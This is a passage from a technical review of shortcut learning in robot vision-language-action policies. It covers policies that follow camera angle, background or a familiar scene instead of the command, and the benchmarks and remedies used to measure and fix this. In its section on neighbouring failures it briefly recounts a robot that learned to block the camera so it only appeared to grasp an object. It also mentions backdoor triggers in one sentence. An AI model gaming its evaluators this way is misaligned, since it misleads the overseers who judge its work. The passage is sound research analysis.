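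Ide, Nishizawa and colleagues (2026) ran nearly this experiment in *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties*. They took a version of π0.5 already fine-tuned on LIBERO and trained it further on single tasks from the Object suite, using script-generated demonstrations. Before and after this training, they tested it with the target object in its standard positions and 4 to 12 centimetres away. To make sure the new positions were workable, they kept only those where a different model succeeded at least 75 per cent of the time. On one task, success stayed at 100 per cent in the standard positions but fell from 93.3 to 34.7 per cent in the new ones. Success in the new positions fell in all 21 combinations of task and training recipe.

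The conditions changed in the same way before and after the additional training, so that change alone cannot explain the fall. The training made the policy more dependent on the standard positions, and this was not visible in the standard score. However, the result is limited as evidence about commands, because Ide and colleagues moved an object and left the request unchanged. When they swapped the instructions in LIBERO's Goal suite, where ten tasks share a scene, every model they tested carried out the new request in at least 75.8 per cent of trials. The size of the effect also depended on the data. After fine-tuning on LIBERO's own human demonstrations, success in the other positions fell by only 6.6 points on average.

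In the same study, two models, π0.5 and X-VLA, both succeeded about 98 per cent of the time in the standard positions. In the other positions, π0.5 succeeded 89.5 per cent of the time and X-VLA 22.1 per cent. Among high scorers, the standard-position score no longer indicated which policy was more widely capable. Ide and colleagues call this underspecification, meaning that the tested conditions do not determine how a model behaves elsewhere.

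The benchmark score fits Goodhart's law well. When researchers select policies by their score, they admit ones that rely on the table, and this weakens the correlation between score and command-following. The objection concerns the wrong correlation, the one between the table and the task, which this selection does not weaken. The clearest demonstration so far, however, comes from VQA-CP rather than from robots.

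Goodhart's law partly fits the imitation loss. Early in training, a lower loss goes with a more capable robot. Once the policy has learned to move well, lowering the loss further may do nothing for command-following if the scene nearly determines the task. This corresponds to the weak form of the law. But on such data the loss could never distinguish following the command from following the cue, so it is more accurate to say it was uninformative about this difference from the start than that it became so. The law fits the cue only loosely, and distribution shift better describes the cue's failure.

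### Neighbouring failures

Several other failures look similar from the outside. They differ in what goes wrong and in which experiment reveals it.

The closest problem in imitation learning is causal confusion, in which a policy relies on something that accompanies the expert's action but does not cause it. In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) describe a car whose dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes. A network trained on recordings of the driver may learn to brake only when the light is on, so it never starts braking. In their experiments, they gave policies the expert's previous action as an extra input, which in the video game Pong was a number drawn in the corner of the picture. The Pong policy with this number predicted the expert's moves on unseen recordings better than the policy without it, but earned fewer points when it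 played. They also cite an earlier driving study in which a policy that received the car's recent path predicted the recordings better but had about twice as many collisions.

In these experiments, the link breaks as soon as the policy takes control, without a tester changing anything, because the previous action is now the policy's own, not the expert's. A scene shortcut can keep working after that, and fails only when somebody gives a different command. Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, nevertheless count robot policies that depend on the camera's viewpoint and ignore the instruction as cases of causal confusion. They note that one earlier paper rejected the term and blamed a shift in the policy's inputs, driven by feedback from its own actions, but they consider the hazard the same under either name.

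Goal misgeneralisation describes the scene shortcut even more closely. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent by trial and error on CoinRun, a video game in which it had to get past obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent still avoided the obstacles well but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. Placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. In another experiment, an agent that had always found cheese in the top right corner of a maze still went to that corner when the cheese was somewhere else.

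*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) extended the idea to any learning system, including those that learn without rewards. Under its definition, a model misgeneralizes when, in a new situation, it is still capable of the intended task but its behaviour fits some other goal. "Capable" means that a little further training would be enough for the model to do the task well. The definition does not require the model to represent a goal internally.

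Their main example is an agent that learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. They replaced the expert with a partner that always took a wrong order, and the agent followed it anyway, although its input included the penalties it was receiving. When they instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which they class as a loss of capability, not goal misgeneralisation. A robot that neatly delivers the soup when asked for the sauce meets both conditions, provided it could quickly learn to fetch the sauce from that table, but an arm that flails at an unfamiliar table does not.

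Reward hacking starts from a faulty objective. In an experiment that OpenAI described in 2017, human evaluators judged whether a robot had grasped an object. Training rewarded the robot for appearing to grasp it, and the robot learned to hold its gripper between the camera and the object. Behaviour cloning has no reward to exploit, and a demonstration of the soup going into the basket is a correct response to a request for the soup. Still, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that goal misspecification and goal misgeneralisation can occur together. A robot dataset with wrong or empty captions gives the policy a faulty objective, and the policy may also learn a scene shortcut.

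In plain overfitting, a model learns accidental details of individual training examples. The standard check is to test it on new examples from the same source, where an overfitted model performs worse. Shortcut policies pass this check because the cue is just as reliable in the new examples. In de Haan and colleagues' experiments, the error on unseen recordings was close to zero even for the policies that then failed at the task.

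An attacker plants a backdoor trigger in a model to call up a chosen behaviour later, whereas a shortcut's trigger arises by accident from how people collected the data.

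## Camera angle and background as a substitute for the command

A shortcut is easiest to recognise when the cue, such as the camera's position, has no bearing on which task someone wants. If data collectors film each task from a different angle, a policy can learn to choose the task by the camera angle.

Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, describe such a failure in three policies trained on Open X-Embodiment, a pool of more than a million robot recordings from many separately collected datasets. In SimplerEnv, they instructed the policies to "put the spoon on the towel", a task from the Bridge dataset. All three consistently went to pick up a coke can, a task found only in another dataset, RT-1. The instruction was in the training data, so unfamiliar wording does not explain the mistake. The researchers blame features such as viewpoint, background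 and texture, but acknowledge that they did not identify which ones the policies relied on.

### Two tasks filmed from two sides

To isolate the camera angle, Xing and colleagues put a tissue bag, a snack bag and a plate in front of a real robot arm. They recorded 20 demonstrations of the arm placing the tissue bag on the plate, filmed from the left, and 20 of it placing the snack bag there, filmed from the right. Both bags were on the table every time. After fine-tuning π0 on these recordings, they swapped the cameras between the two commands, for example by asking for the snack bag while giving the policy the left camera's picture.

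People then watched a video of each trial and scored it 1 if the arm clearly went for the wrong bag, 0.5 if its behaviour was ambiguous, and 0 if it tried to follow the instruction, even if it failed. The shortcut degree is the average of these scores.

| Training data | Shortcut degree | Success on crossed pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Two tasks, each filmed from its own side | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| The same, plus a third object filmed from both sides | 0 | 0.75 |
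| The same two tasks, plus synthetic views from the opposite side | 0.15 | 0.55 |

The demonstrations with the third object paired each camera angle with two different requests. This was enough to eliminate the observed shortcut, even though the demonstrations never showed the snack bag from the left or the tissue bag from the right. For the synthetic views, an image-generation model supplied these missing combinations by redrawing each picture as if from the other camera.

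The samples are small, with only ten trials per condition. If each crossed pair counts as one condition, the success rates correspond to 4, 15 and 11 trials out of 20. The improvement over the first row is large, but the two remedies differ by only four trials. Adding the third object also gave the policy more demonstrations, and the researchers report no comparison with an equal number of extra demonstrations of the original pairs. However, the synthetic views also improved the success rate without adding new movements, which makes the quantity of demonstrations a less likely explanation.

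In another experiment, the two tasks differed in background as well as camera angle. The arm moved a banana on a yellow tablecloth and a watermelon on a bare table. Xing and colleagues edited the recorded pictures to swap the fruits between the two scenes, which lowered the shortcut degree from 0.8 to 0.25. A similar procedure in SimplerEnv lowered it from 1.0 to 0.68. For these edits, they measured whether the arm went for the right object, not whether it finished the task.

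### How fragmented data link a cue to a task

Xing and colleagues argue that large robot datasets have the same structure as the two-camera experiment. They used pretrained networks to measure how much the pictures and instructions varied in 27 datasets from Open X-Embodiment. Each dataset varied far less than common collections of web images, partly because laboratories seldom move their cameras or change their furniture. The datasets also had little in common with one another, which the researchers call fragmentation. Only 165 of 182,158 tasks appeared in more than one dataset, so a policy that recognises the laboratory from the background can rule out nearly every task recorded elsewhere.

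They express the strength of the link between cue and task as normalised mutual information. With T for the task and Z for the camera angle, as before, it is

2 × I(T; Z) / (H(T) + H(Z))

The value is 0 if task and camera angle are independent and 1 if each determines the other. The derivation assumes that the two sub-datasets have equal weight and share no tasks or camera angles, and that task and angle are independent within each sub-dataset.

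1. The task reveals which sub-dataset a demonstration comes from, which is worth one bit. The rest of the uncertainty about the task lies within the sub-datasets, so H(T) = 1 + (H(T₁) + H(T₂)) / 2.
2. By the same reasoning, H(Z) = 1 + (H(Z₁) + H(Z₂)) / 2.
3. The camera angle also reveals the sub-dataset, but says nothing more about the task. Therefore I(T; Z) = 1 bit.
4. Let C be the sum of the four entropies within the sub-datasets. Substituting gives 2 / (2 + C/2), which equals 4 / (C + 4).

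If each sub-dataset has one task and one camera angle, C is 0 and the value is 1. If each has four equally common tasks and four equally common angles, each of the four entropies is 2 bits, so C is 8 bits and the value falls to 1/3.

Xing and colleagues conclude that variety within sub-datasets weakens the shortcut. The formula supports this only in part. The variety lowers the normalised mutual information by increasing the entropies in the denominator, but the mutual information stays at one bit. The earlier bound on the instruction's benefit depends instead on H(T | Z), which here rises only with the variety of tasks.

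| In each sub-dataset | C in bits | Normalised mutual information | Uncertainty about the task once the angle is known |
|---|---|---|---|
| One task, one angle | 0 | 1 | 0 bits |
| One task, four angles | 4 | 1/2 | 0 bits |
| Four tasks, one angle | 4 | 1/2 | 2 bits |
| Four tasks, four angles | 8 | 1/3 | 2 bits |

With one task and four angles, the camera angle still determines the task completely, although the normalised value has halved. More camera angles may help in practice by making the cue harder to learn, but the formula does not show this.

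A further proposition covers sub-datasets that share some tasks or angles, and gives an upper limit that falls as the overlap grows. Its proof assumes that shared values contribute no mutual information. This is true if they are equally common in both sub-datasets, but not in general, so the proposition is better treated as an intuition. In the experiment with the third object, for example, splitting each camera's demonstrations evenly between the two objects filmed there would reduce the mutual information between task and angle from 1 bit to 0.5 bits.

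### When more camera angles make matters worse

Xing and colleagues tested these ideas on LIBERO's Spatial suite. They divided tasks into two groups, filmed each group from its own range of angles, and then swapped the ranges. They trained π0, a smaller VLA called MiniVLA, and Diffusion Policy, which receives no instruction. Widening each range or moving the two ranges closer together reduced all three policies' reliance on the shortcut. The policies generally stopped going to the wrong place before they began succeeding at the right one.

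The researchers chose the angles separately for each model, looking for the range where its behaviour changed. The results therefore show the direction of the effect, but not which model is more robust or how often the shortcut would occur in an ordinary dataset. They had also removed one of the suite's two bowls, so a policy could identify the task from the remaining bowl's position and pass without using the instruction. The two-bag experiment is a better test of command-following because the picture did not reveal which bag to move.

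More variety had the opposite effect when Xing and colleagues increased the number of camera angles from two to ten and gave each task its own angle. MiniVLA's success on the crossed combinations fell to zero, although they tested it with the same positions and angles in both cases. With two angles, five tasks shared each one, so the angle still left log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits, of uncertainty about the task. With ten, the angle identified the task and left no uncertainty. The formula does not apply here because task and angle were no longer independent within each group.

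The background can become correlated with the task by accident. In a dataset from Berkeley, people moved about in the background while the researchers worked through a series of tasks, so the background changed along with the task. In Language Table, another dataset in the pool, the lighting changed from time to time, but independently of the task. Its images also form separate clusters, but the clusters don't indicate the task.

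### Different policies trained on the same data

Gerigk and colleagues found that policies trained on the same data differed greatly in how often they took the shortcut, so the data alone don't determine the outcome. They used two tasks from LIBERO's Spatial suite, each with its own camera angle, and recorded a shortcut if the gripper first closed nearer to the wrong bowl position than to the correct one. They then built a second test in RoboTwin, a simulator of a two-armed robot. The robot had to place a block on a mat to its left or right, and in training the background colour always matched the correct side.

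| Policy | Shortcut rate, camera angle | Success on crossed pairs, camera angle | Shortcut rate, background | Success on crossed pairs, background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 0% | 10% | 0% | 5% |
| SmolVLA with an older backbone | 45% | 4% | 100% | 0% |
| SmolVLA with an untrained action expert | 17% | 4% | 100% | 0% |
| MiniVLA | 100% | 0% | Not tested | Not tested |
| π0 | 99% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
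| π0.5 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The camera-angle figures are for the largest of three differences in angle. SmolVLA never took the shortcut, but it still failed about nine times out of ten when the pairs were crossed. In the background test it succeeded in 98 per cent of trials with the trained pairs, so its failures there were not due to a general inability to perform the task. A low shortcut rate therefore does not mean that a policy follows commands. Susceptibility also varied with the cue, as SmolVLA with an untrained action expert seldom followed the camera angle but always followed the background.

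SmolVLA and π0 differ in size, pretraining and which parts the developers fine-tune, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the backbone. Comparing versions of SmolVLA with different backbones is more informative. The version in which Gerigk and colleagues used PaliGemma, π0's backbone, was the most prone to shortcuts. A version with Qwen2.5-VL, the strongest of the backbones on general benchmarks, also had a high shortcut rate and a low success rate. In *VLM4VLA*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared nine backbones in a common design, measuring task success but not shortcuts. They likewise found that general benchmark scores had no apparent relation to success in SimplerEnv or on LIBERO's Long suite, although the scores did track success in a third simulator, Calvin.

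### Measuring the shortcut inside the policy

Gerigk and colleagues also looked for signs of the shortcut in the policy's internal state, without running the robot. They took the action tokens, which are the vectors that the policy turns into movements, and averaged them into a single vector h(x) for a given picture and instruction x. They did this for both training pairs to obtain two reference points. For a crossed pair, c_task is the reference point with the same instruction and c_cue is the one with the same camera angle. The action margin is

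m(x) = (‖h(x) − c_task‖ − ‖h(x) − c_cue‖) / ‖c_task − c_cue‖

where ‖ ‖ denotes the distance between two vectors. Suppose the reference points are 10 units apart, and the vector for a crossed pair lies 9 units from c_task and 3 from c_cue. The margin is (9 − 3) / 10 = 0.6, which means that the policy's internal state is closer to the one it had when doing the other task. A negative margin means that it is closer to the commanded task.

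The researchers calculated the margin from the first picture of each episode for seven models at three differences in camera angle. The ranking of these 21 cases by margin closely matched their ranking by shortcut rate (Kendall's τ = 0.83, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones). The cases are not independent, since each model appears three times. The method also requires someone to suspect a particular cue in advance, because the crossed pairs have to be built around it.

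Gerigk and colleagues then used a technique called attention knockout. Attention is the mechanism by which one part of the network draws information from another. One layer at a time, they stopped the action tokens from drawing on the picture, the instruction, the robot's joint positions or the other action tokens, and recalculated the margin. If the margin fell, the blocked source had been pushing the policy towards the cue.

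In π0, SmolVLA and the version of SmolVLA with an older backbone, the picture pushed the action tokens towards the cue in the early layers. In SmolVLA, the instruction moved them back towards the commanded task in later layers, but in the models that took the shortcut more often, this correction was weak or even went the wrong way. The experiment is stronger evidence than a correlation because it changes the model's computation, but it measures the effect on the action margin, not on the robot's movement.

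### Task scrubbing

Gerigk and colleagues used these results to design task scrubbing, a training method that makes the picture less predictive of the task. It adapts gradient reversal, a technique from *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015). It adds the following steps during training.

1. The policy encodes the camera pictures, and a small classifier tries to predict the task from the average of the resulting codes.
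2. The training algorithm adjusts the classifier to make its predictions more accurate.
3. Before the correction passes back into the part of the policy that encodes the pictures, the algorithm multiplies it by −1. A change that would have helped the classifier becomes one that hinders it.
4. The policy continues to learn the recorded movements as usual. The total loss is the action loss plus w times the classifier's loss, where w sets the strength of the intervention.

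As a result, the way the picture encodes the task keeps changing, while the instruction stays the same. The policy can then predict the movements more reliably from the instruction. The classifier is needed only during training.

| Policy | Crossed pairs, camera angle | Trained pairs, camera angle | Crossed pairs, background | Trained pairs, background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 10% → 73% | 62% → 74% | 5% → 86% | 98% → 95% |
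| SmolVLA with an older backbone | 4% → 64% | 37% → 66% | 0% → 83% | 90% → 89% |
| SmolVLA with an untrained action expert | 4% → 64% | 34% → 66% | 0% → 45% | 95% → 50% |
| MiniVLA | 0% → 26% | 50% → 44% | Not tested | Not tested |
| π0 | 0% → 48% | 70% → 69% | 0% → 62% | 94% → 85% |
| π0.5 | 0% → 28% | 66% → 45% | 0% → 39% | 97% → 57% |

The figures are success rates before and after scrubbing. The shortcut rate fell to zero for every policy except π0.5, for which it fell to 28 per cent in the camera-angle test and 39 per cent in the background test. The camera-angle result for π0.5 combines three training runs. The policies from two runs no longer used the shortcut, while the policy from the third still used it in about 90 per cent of trials.

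On a real two-armed robot, the researchers trained two versions of SmolVLA to place a cup on the left or right. In training, the cup's colour and a towel in the background both matched the side. On the crossed pairs, scrubbing raised success from 47.5 to 92.5 per cent for standard SmolVLA and from 0 to 100 per cent for the version with the older backbone. When the cup's colour was the only cue, success without scrubbing was higher, and scrubbing raised it from 77.5 to 95 per cent for the standard version and from 57.5 to 87.5 per cent for the other. Each figure comes from a single training run.

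Gerigk and colleagues chose w for each model and simulated test using one training run, partly by its success on crossed pairs. They therefore used the same kind of test for tuning and evaluation, as had happened with VQA-CP. A developer who does not know the cue could not tune the method this way, and the researchers say there is still no reliable way to set w from the training pairs alone. The method also needs a task label for every recording, and they tested it only with two tasks at a time.

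The researchers also tried penalising the policy directly for paying attention to the picture. This worked for the SmolVLA versions they tested, but π0 still took the shortcut in 68 per cent of trials and π0.5 in 79 per cent. In all of these policies, the penalty raised "language share" above 90 per cent. Language share is their measure of how much the instruction, compared with the cue, shifts the action tokens between the two tasks. A high language share is evidently not enough to show that the command controls the movement.

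After scrubbing, the policy relied less on the information that identified the task, but a simple classifier trained on the finished policy could still recover the task from the encoded pictures. Removing all of that information could do harm, because a policy needs the camera's position to aim. Jiang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Do You Know Where Your Camera Is?*, found that policies often infer this position from the table and floor. When they varied the robot's position on the table and the table's position on the floor, a policy called ACT did worse on all six simulated tasks. Here the background helped the policy carry out its task rather than replacing a command.

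### Data or architecture

The two accounts are compatible. Xing and colleagues mostly kept the model the same and changed the data, which shows that the pairing of cue and task can cause the shortcut. Gerigk and colleagues showed that this pairing doesn't make the shortcut inevitable, by changing the model without changing the data. Neither study measures how much each factor matters in a policy trained on thousands of tasks.

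The evidence that new data helps is strongest when the new recordings break the pairing between a visual cue and an action. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a robot that had to pull a book off a shelf horizontally or vertically, depending on whether another book lay on top. In the demonstrations, a white background usually accompanied the horizontal pull. Against a white background, the policy often pulled horizontally even when this made the upper book fall, and it succeeded in 44 per cent of trials. Rebalancing the demonstrations raised success to 84 per cent.

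Data that leave the pairing intact help much less. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) repeated the camera-angle test with five LIBERO tasks on each side. The basic policy never completed the commanded task on crossed pairs and had a shortcut degree of 0.73. Adding a large set of recordings from other sources, altered to vary the viewpoint, background and lighting, raised success on the trained pairs from 68 to 82 per cent but lowered the shortcut degree only to 0.69. Training on the same recordings with a different objective, designed to separate the task from its visual setting, lowered it to 0.05.

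Pretraining the action expert may also affect whether a model takes the shortcut, as Xu and colleagues argued when they proposed APT. The SmolVLA results are consistent with this, since the version with an untrained action expert always followed the background and the pretrained version never did. But π0 and π0.5 had also undergone action pretraining, and both took the shortcut almost every time. Xing and colleagues had cited π0.5 as good practice because its developers carefully controlled the variety in its training data, yet it still took the shortcut after Gerigk and colleagues fine-tuned it on two tasks with a matching cue.

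Some preferences are common to many architectures. Qi, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Up Strategically*, fine-tuned six policies on data in which two properties always went together, such as blue with stars and red with cups. They then asked for a blue cup when the table held only a blue star and a red cup. All six policies followed colour more often than object type. When the policy chose one of the two, π0.5 followed colour about 79 per cent of the time and OpenVLA-OFT about 59 per cent. These cues were words in the command, not features of the camera or background, so the result is only indirect evidence about visual shortcuts.

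## Familiar scenes as a substitute for the command

The objects on the table, unlike the camera's position, affect which task somebody might want, since it makes no sense to ask a robot to open a drawer if there isn't one. But when a scene allows several tasks, the command should decide between them. A policy with a scene shortcut does the task that usually went with the scene in training, regardless of the command.

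Researchers test for this shortcut in two ways. One is to remove the instruction, or replace it with nonsense, and see whether the robot still does the usual task. The other is to ask for a different task that is possible in the same scene. The second test is stricter because the command no longer matches the scene's usual task.

### Taking the instruction away

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, replaced the instruction "Pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket" with strings such as "xxx". The arm still reached for the salad dressing, with nearly the same movement as before. With the proper instruction but no bottle on the table, it reached for where the bottle usually stood and closed its gripper on air. When the researchers put alphabet soup there instead, it picked up the soup. They illustrate these cases with single examples and give no success rate for nonsense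 instructions, so it is unclear how common the behaviour is. They do report that policies that scored above 90 per cent on LIBERO mostly failed when the researchers moved the objects or changed the task.

Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) came to suspect the same thing in *LIBERO-Plus*, after testing the robustness of ten policies to seven kinds of change, including a moved camera, a different starting pose for the arm, and reworded instructions. Rewording lowered success by 25.3 percentage points on average, the second-smallest effect of the seven. OpenVLA-OFT's success rate fell from 97.1 to 81.5 per cent with reworded instructions, but to 37.2 per cent when the arm started in a different pose.

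A small loss from rewording could mean that a policy understands paraphrases well or that it picks out a few key words. Fei and colleagues thought the second explanation unlikely because some of their rewordings described the object instead of naming it. To test whether the words mattered at all, they gave OpenVLA-OFT a blank instruction, and its success on LIBERO's Object suite hardly changed. They concluded that the model behaves in practice like a policy with no language input.

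*Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) repeated the test with more policies. The table gives their success rates in per cent, first with the correct instruction and then with an empty one.

| Policy | Object | Spatial | Long | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100.0 → 96.0 | 92.0 → 58.0 | No figure | 98.0 → 12.0 |
| π0.5 | 91.0 → 31.6 | 91.0 → 55.0 | 86.4 → 56.6 | 92.6 → 5.8 |
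| X-VLA | 100.0 → 60.0 | 98.0 → 48.0 | 87.6 → 28.0 | 94.0 → 10.0 |
| GR00T N1.5 | 93.0 → 70.0 | No figure | 83.0 → 67.0 | 97.0 → 0.0 |

The figures for π0.5 come from 500 episodes per suite. In a smaller run of 50 episodes, it scored 22 per cent on Object and 6 per cent on Goal. *When Vision Overrides Language* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports higher figures for the same policy without instructions, including 56.6 per cent on Object. Part of the difference may come from the starting layouts, since Grant and colleagues started every episode of a task from the same layout in their larger run. Both groups found that removing the instructions barely affected OpenVLA-OFT on Object but made every policy they tested on Goal fail almost completely.

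Fei and colleagues reported that a blank instruction significantly hurt OpenVLA-OFT only on the Long suite, and suggested that longer tasks need more guidance from the instruction. Fang and colleagues' test contradicts that result. The same policy's success rate fell only from 94.5 to 85.0 per cent on Long, but from 97.9 to 10.0 per cent on Goal.

### Why the Goal suite is different

The Goal suite has by far the highest scene entropy of the four because all ten of its tasks start from the same picture. A policy that received no instruction and always carried out the same task perfectly would succeed in every trial of that task and fail in every trial of the other nine, for an average of 10 per cent. A policy that picked one of the ten at random would have the same expected average. Hou and Zhao (2026) state the general rule in *LangGap* that with k tasks in a scene, a policy that ignores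 language can succeed at most 1/k of the time.

Several scores on Goal are close to this limit. OpenVLA-OFT scored 10 and 12 per cent in the two studies, and X-VLA scored 10 per cent. GR00T scored zero, so the arm did not complete even the one task in ten that a blind choice would have got right.

Grant and colleagues conclude that language becomes necessary only when the scene is ambiguous. For a trained policy, that has to mean ambiguous in its training data. The tables in the Object suite look ambiguous to a person, because each one holds six objects that the arm could put in the basket, but each table had only one task in the training data.

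### What an empty instruction can and cannot show

Some policies stop doing the usual task when the instruction is empty. SmolVLA's success rate on the Object suite fell from 89.2 per cent to zero. It also failed in all 12 trials with an empty, one-word or irrelevant instruction, but succeeded in 11 of 12 with the right one. Yet on the easy tasks of MetaWorld, another simulated benchmark, a different version of SmolVLA succeeded in 82 per cent of trials without an instruction and 85 per cent with one.

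An empty instruction differs from the policy's training examples, which normally included a sentence. That difference alone may disrupt the robot's movement, so a failure with an empty instruction does not show that the policy normally uses what the sentence says.

Lian and colleagues avoided this difficulty by training a policy without instructions from the start. On 24 tasks from RoboCasa, a simulated household benchmark, it succeeded 44.6 per cent of the time, compared with 47.8 per cent for a policy trained with instructions. In one of these tasks, the policy trained without instructions put a can in a drawer and closed the drawer when it saw the two objects. Both policies failed more than half the time, so most of their failures had a cause other than a missing instruction.

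On LIBERO, the policy without instructions scored 90.2 per cent on Spatial and 86.0 on Long, compared with 97.8 and 92.0 for the policy with instructions. On Goal, it scored 9.8 per cent, again almost exactly what a blind choice among ten tasks would give, while the policy with instructions scored 97.4. Like the scores of the question-only models, these scores mainly reflect the dataset.

Doing the usual task, such as fetching the soup, may be a reasonable guess when the instruction is empty, and it doesn't disobey any command. To test whether a command can override that guess, researchers have to ask for a different task.

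### Asking for something else

In a small test, Fei and colleagues asked for the tomato sauce in a scene where the policy had learned to fetch the alphabet soup. The success rate fell almost to zero, and the arm tended to go for the soup instead.

Fang and colleagues built a benchmark called LIBERO-CF around the idea. It assigns 50 new but feasible tasks to existing LIBERO scenes. Some ask for objects that had only been part of the background, some have several steps, and 15 involve objects that were absent from fine-tuning. The researchers recorded whether the gripper touched the requested object and whether the arm completed the requested task, and did the same for the task the policy had learned in that scene.

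| Policy | Touched the requested object | Completed the requested task | Touched the usual object | Completed the usual task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 0.4% | 83.6% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 28.8% | 9.6% | 63.0% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 30.8% | 13.2% | 65.6% | 60.9% |

Touching an object is weak evidence that the robot chose it, because the gripper can brush against one object on its way to another. In one group of tasks, π0 touched the requested object in 70.9 per cent of trials and the usual one in 37.1 per cent, so it must have touched both in some trials.

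The command had some effect on π0.5. In 50 trials with the usual instruction, its grasps clustered tightly around the usual object. With a new instruction, they spread over the usual object and the requested one, and with no instruction, they went mostly to the usual object.

A policy might fail at a new task because it lacks the skill, whatever the instruction. To examine this, Fang and colleagues removed the usual object from the scene and repeated the same requests. Averaged over the three policies, success rose from 20 to 40 per cent, and contact with the requested object rose from 39.0 to 64.4 per cent. The policies could therefore do some tasks that they had failed when the usual object was present. The rise in contact is harder to interpret, since a gripper is more likely to hit the requested object when fewer things are on the table. The policies still failed 60 per cent of the time,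 so lack of skill probably explains some of the original failures.

### Which part of the request goes unheeded

Hou and Zhao varied one part of the request at a time. They kept the 40 original LIBERO tasks and added 59 new ones in the same scenes, after checking in the simulator that each was physically possible. In 20 trials per task, π0.5 succeeded 93.8 per cent of the time on the original tasks and 21.4 per cent on the new ones.

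| What the new request changed | Number of tasks | Success of π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| The object to pick up | 38 | 29.3% |
| The place to put it | 13 | 0% |
| Which of two identical bowls to pick up | 5 | 11.0% |
| The action, such as opening a drawer | 3 | 31.7% |

π0.5 failed all 260 trials in which the instruction named a new destination, such as the stove instead of the plate. Hou and Zhao take this to mean that the policy almost completely ignores where the instruction says to put things. The score alone is not enough to establish that, because a trial counts as a failure whether the arm went to the old destination or dropped the bowl on the way to the new one.

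The success rate with a new object was 37.7 per cent in scenes from the Object suite but only 1.9 per cent in scenes from the Spatial suite, where π0.5 had learned to pick up only bowls. Picking up a ramekin there required an unfamiliar grasp as well as the choice of a different object. Three other policies did worse than π0.5 on the new tasks, but they had completed fewer than half of the original ones, so their low scores are weak evidence of how well they follow language.

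The results from the Goal suite are more surprising, because training had forced π0.5 to use the instruction in this scene. It succeeded in 97 per cent of trials on the ten original tasks, but in only 30 per cent on nine new tasks in the same scene. Ide and colleagues had found that policies usually obeyed when one of the suite's instructions was swapped for another, but all of those instructions came from training. Zhou and colleagues similarly describe a policy that could put a bowl on the stove and could turn the stove on, but failed when a single instruction asked for both. Evidently, a policy can respond correctly to the instructions it was trained on without being able to recombine their parts.

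### Where the arm goes

Jiang and colleagues designed a test that mostly rules out lack of skill as an explanation for failure. They used the Object suite, where every task is to pick up one object and put it in the basket, and replaced that object's name in the command with the name of each other movable object on the table in turn. The verb, destination and starting position stayed the same. Every requested object was visible, within reach and present elsewhere in the training data. They recorded which object the arm made a committed move towards and whether it completed the task.

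| Setting | Policy | Went for the requested object | Completed that task | Went for the original object | Completed the original task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | π0.5 | 13.0% | 11.5% | 86.5% | 69.5% |
| Simulation | GR00T N1.7 | 1.3% | 0.5% | 96.5% | 90.9% |
| Simulation | FastWAM | 0.5% | 0.0% | 98.3% | 95.0% |
| Simulation | LingBot-VA | 1.8% | 1.3% | 96.3% | 84.4% |
| Real arm | π0.5 | 10.8% | 5.8% | 80.8% | 74.2% |
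| Real arm | GR00T N1.7 | 4.2% | 3.3% | 94.2% | 90.8% |

In 86.5 to 98.3 per cent of simulated trials, the robot went to an object nobody had asked for. The world-action models FastWAM and LingBot-VA did no better than the VLAs.

When π0.5 went for the requested object in simulation, it completed the task 88 per cent of the time (11.5 divided by 13.0), compared with 80 per cent for the original object. Those trials may have been the easier ones, but the comparison suggests that the policy often had the skill and applied it to the wrong object. On the real arm, the corresponding figures are 54 and 92 per cent, so unfamiliar grasps seem to have contributed to the failures there.

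The real-arm test used six scenes, each with the same six objects in a different layout, so a policy could not have told the scenes apart by which objects were present. The layout must have been enough to trigger the usual task.

The effect has the same direction in all three studies but varies in size. When π0.5 was asked for a different object in scenes from the Object suite, it succeeded in 5.8 per cent of trials in LIBERO-CF, 11.5 per cent in Jiang and colleagues' test and 37.7 per cent in Hou and Zhao's. Much of this variation may be due to the choice of requested objects, since Hou and Zhao's results for single tasks with a new object ranged from 0 to 80 per cent. A single percentage for how often π0.5 follows a conflicting command would therefore be misleading.

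### Do these policies ignore language?

In tests by Fei and colleagues, rewording the instructions lowered π0's score by 33 points and the original OpenVLA's by 50. A policy that ignored the instructions would have scored the same after the rewording, so "completely" is too strong in their statement that models "tend to ignore language instructions completely".

Jiang and colleagues offer more direct evidence that the policy doesn't completely ignore the command. They corrupted the instructions in two ways and counted how often the policy still completed the original task. In one version, they replaced only the object names with random nouns such as "volcano" or "trophy". In the other, they replaced the whole instruction with a random sentence, such as one about a rusty umbrella resting next to a clock. The success rates for π0.5 were as follows.

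| Suite | Original instruction | Random nouns | Random sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 98.2% | 96.6% | 64.9% |
| Spatial | 98.8% | 99.0% | 66.4% |
| Long | 92.4% | 94.2% | 78.6% |
| Goal | 98.0% | 81.5% | 11.7% |

Random nouns made almost no difference outside the Goal suite, but random sentences lowered success everywhere. GR00T N1.7 showed the same pattern. The world-action models were more sensitive to random nouns, which lowered FastWAM's success on Spatial from 98.2 to 73.6 per cent.

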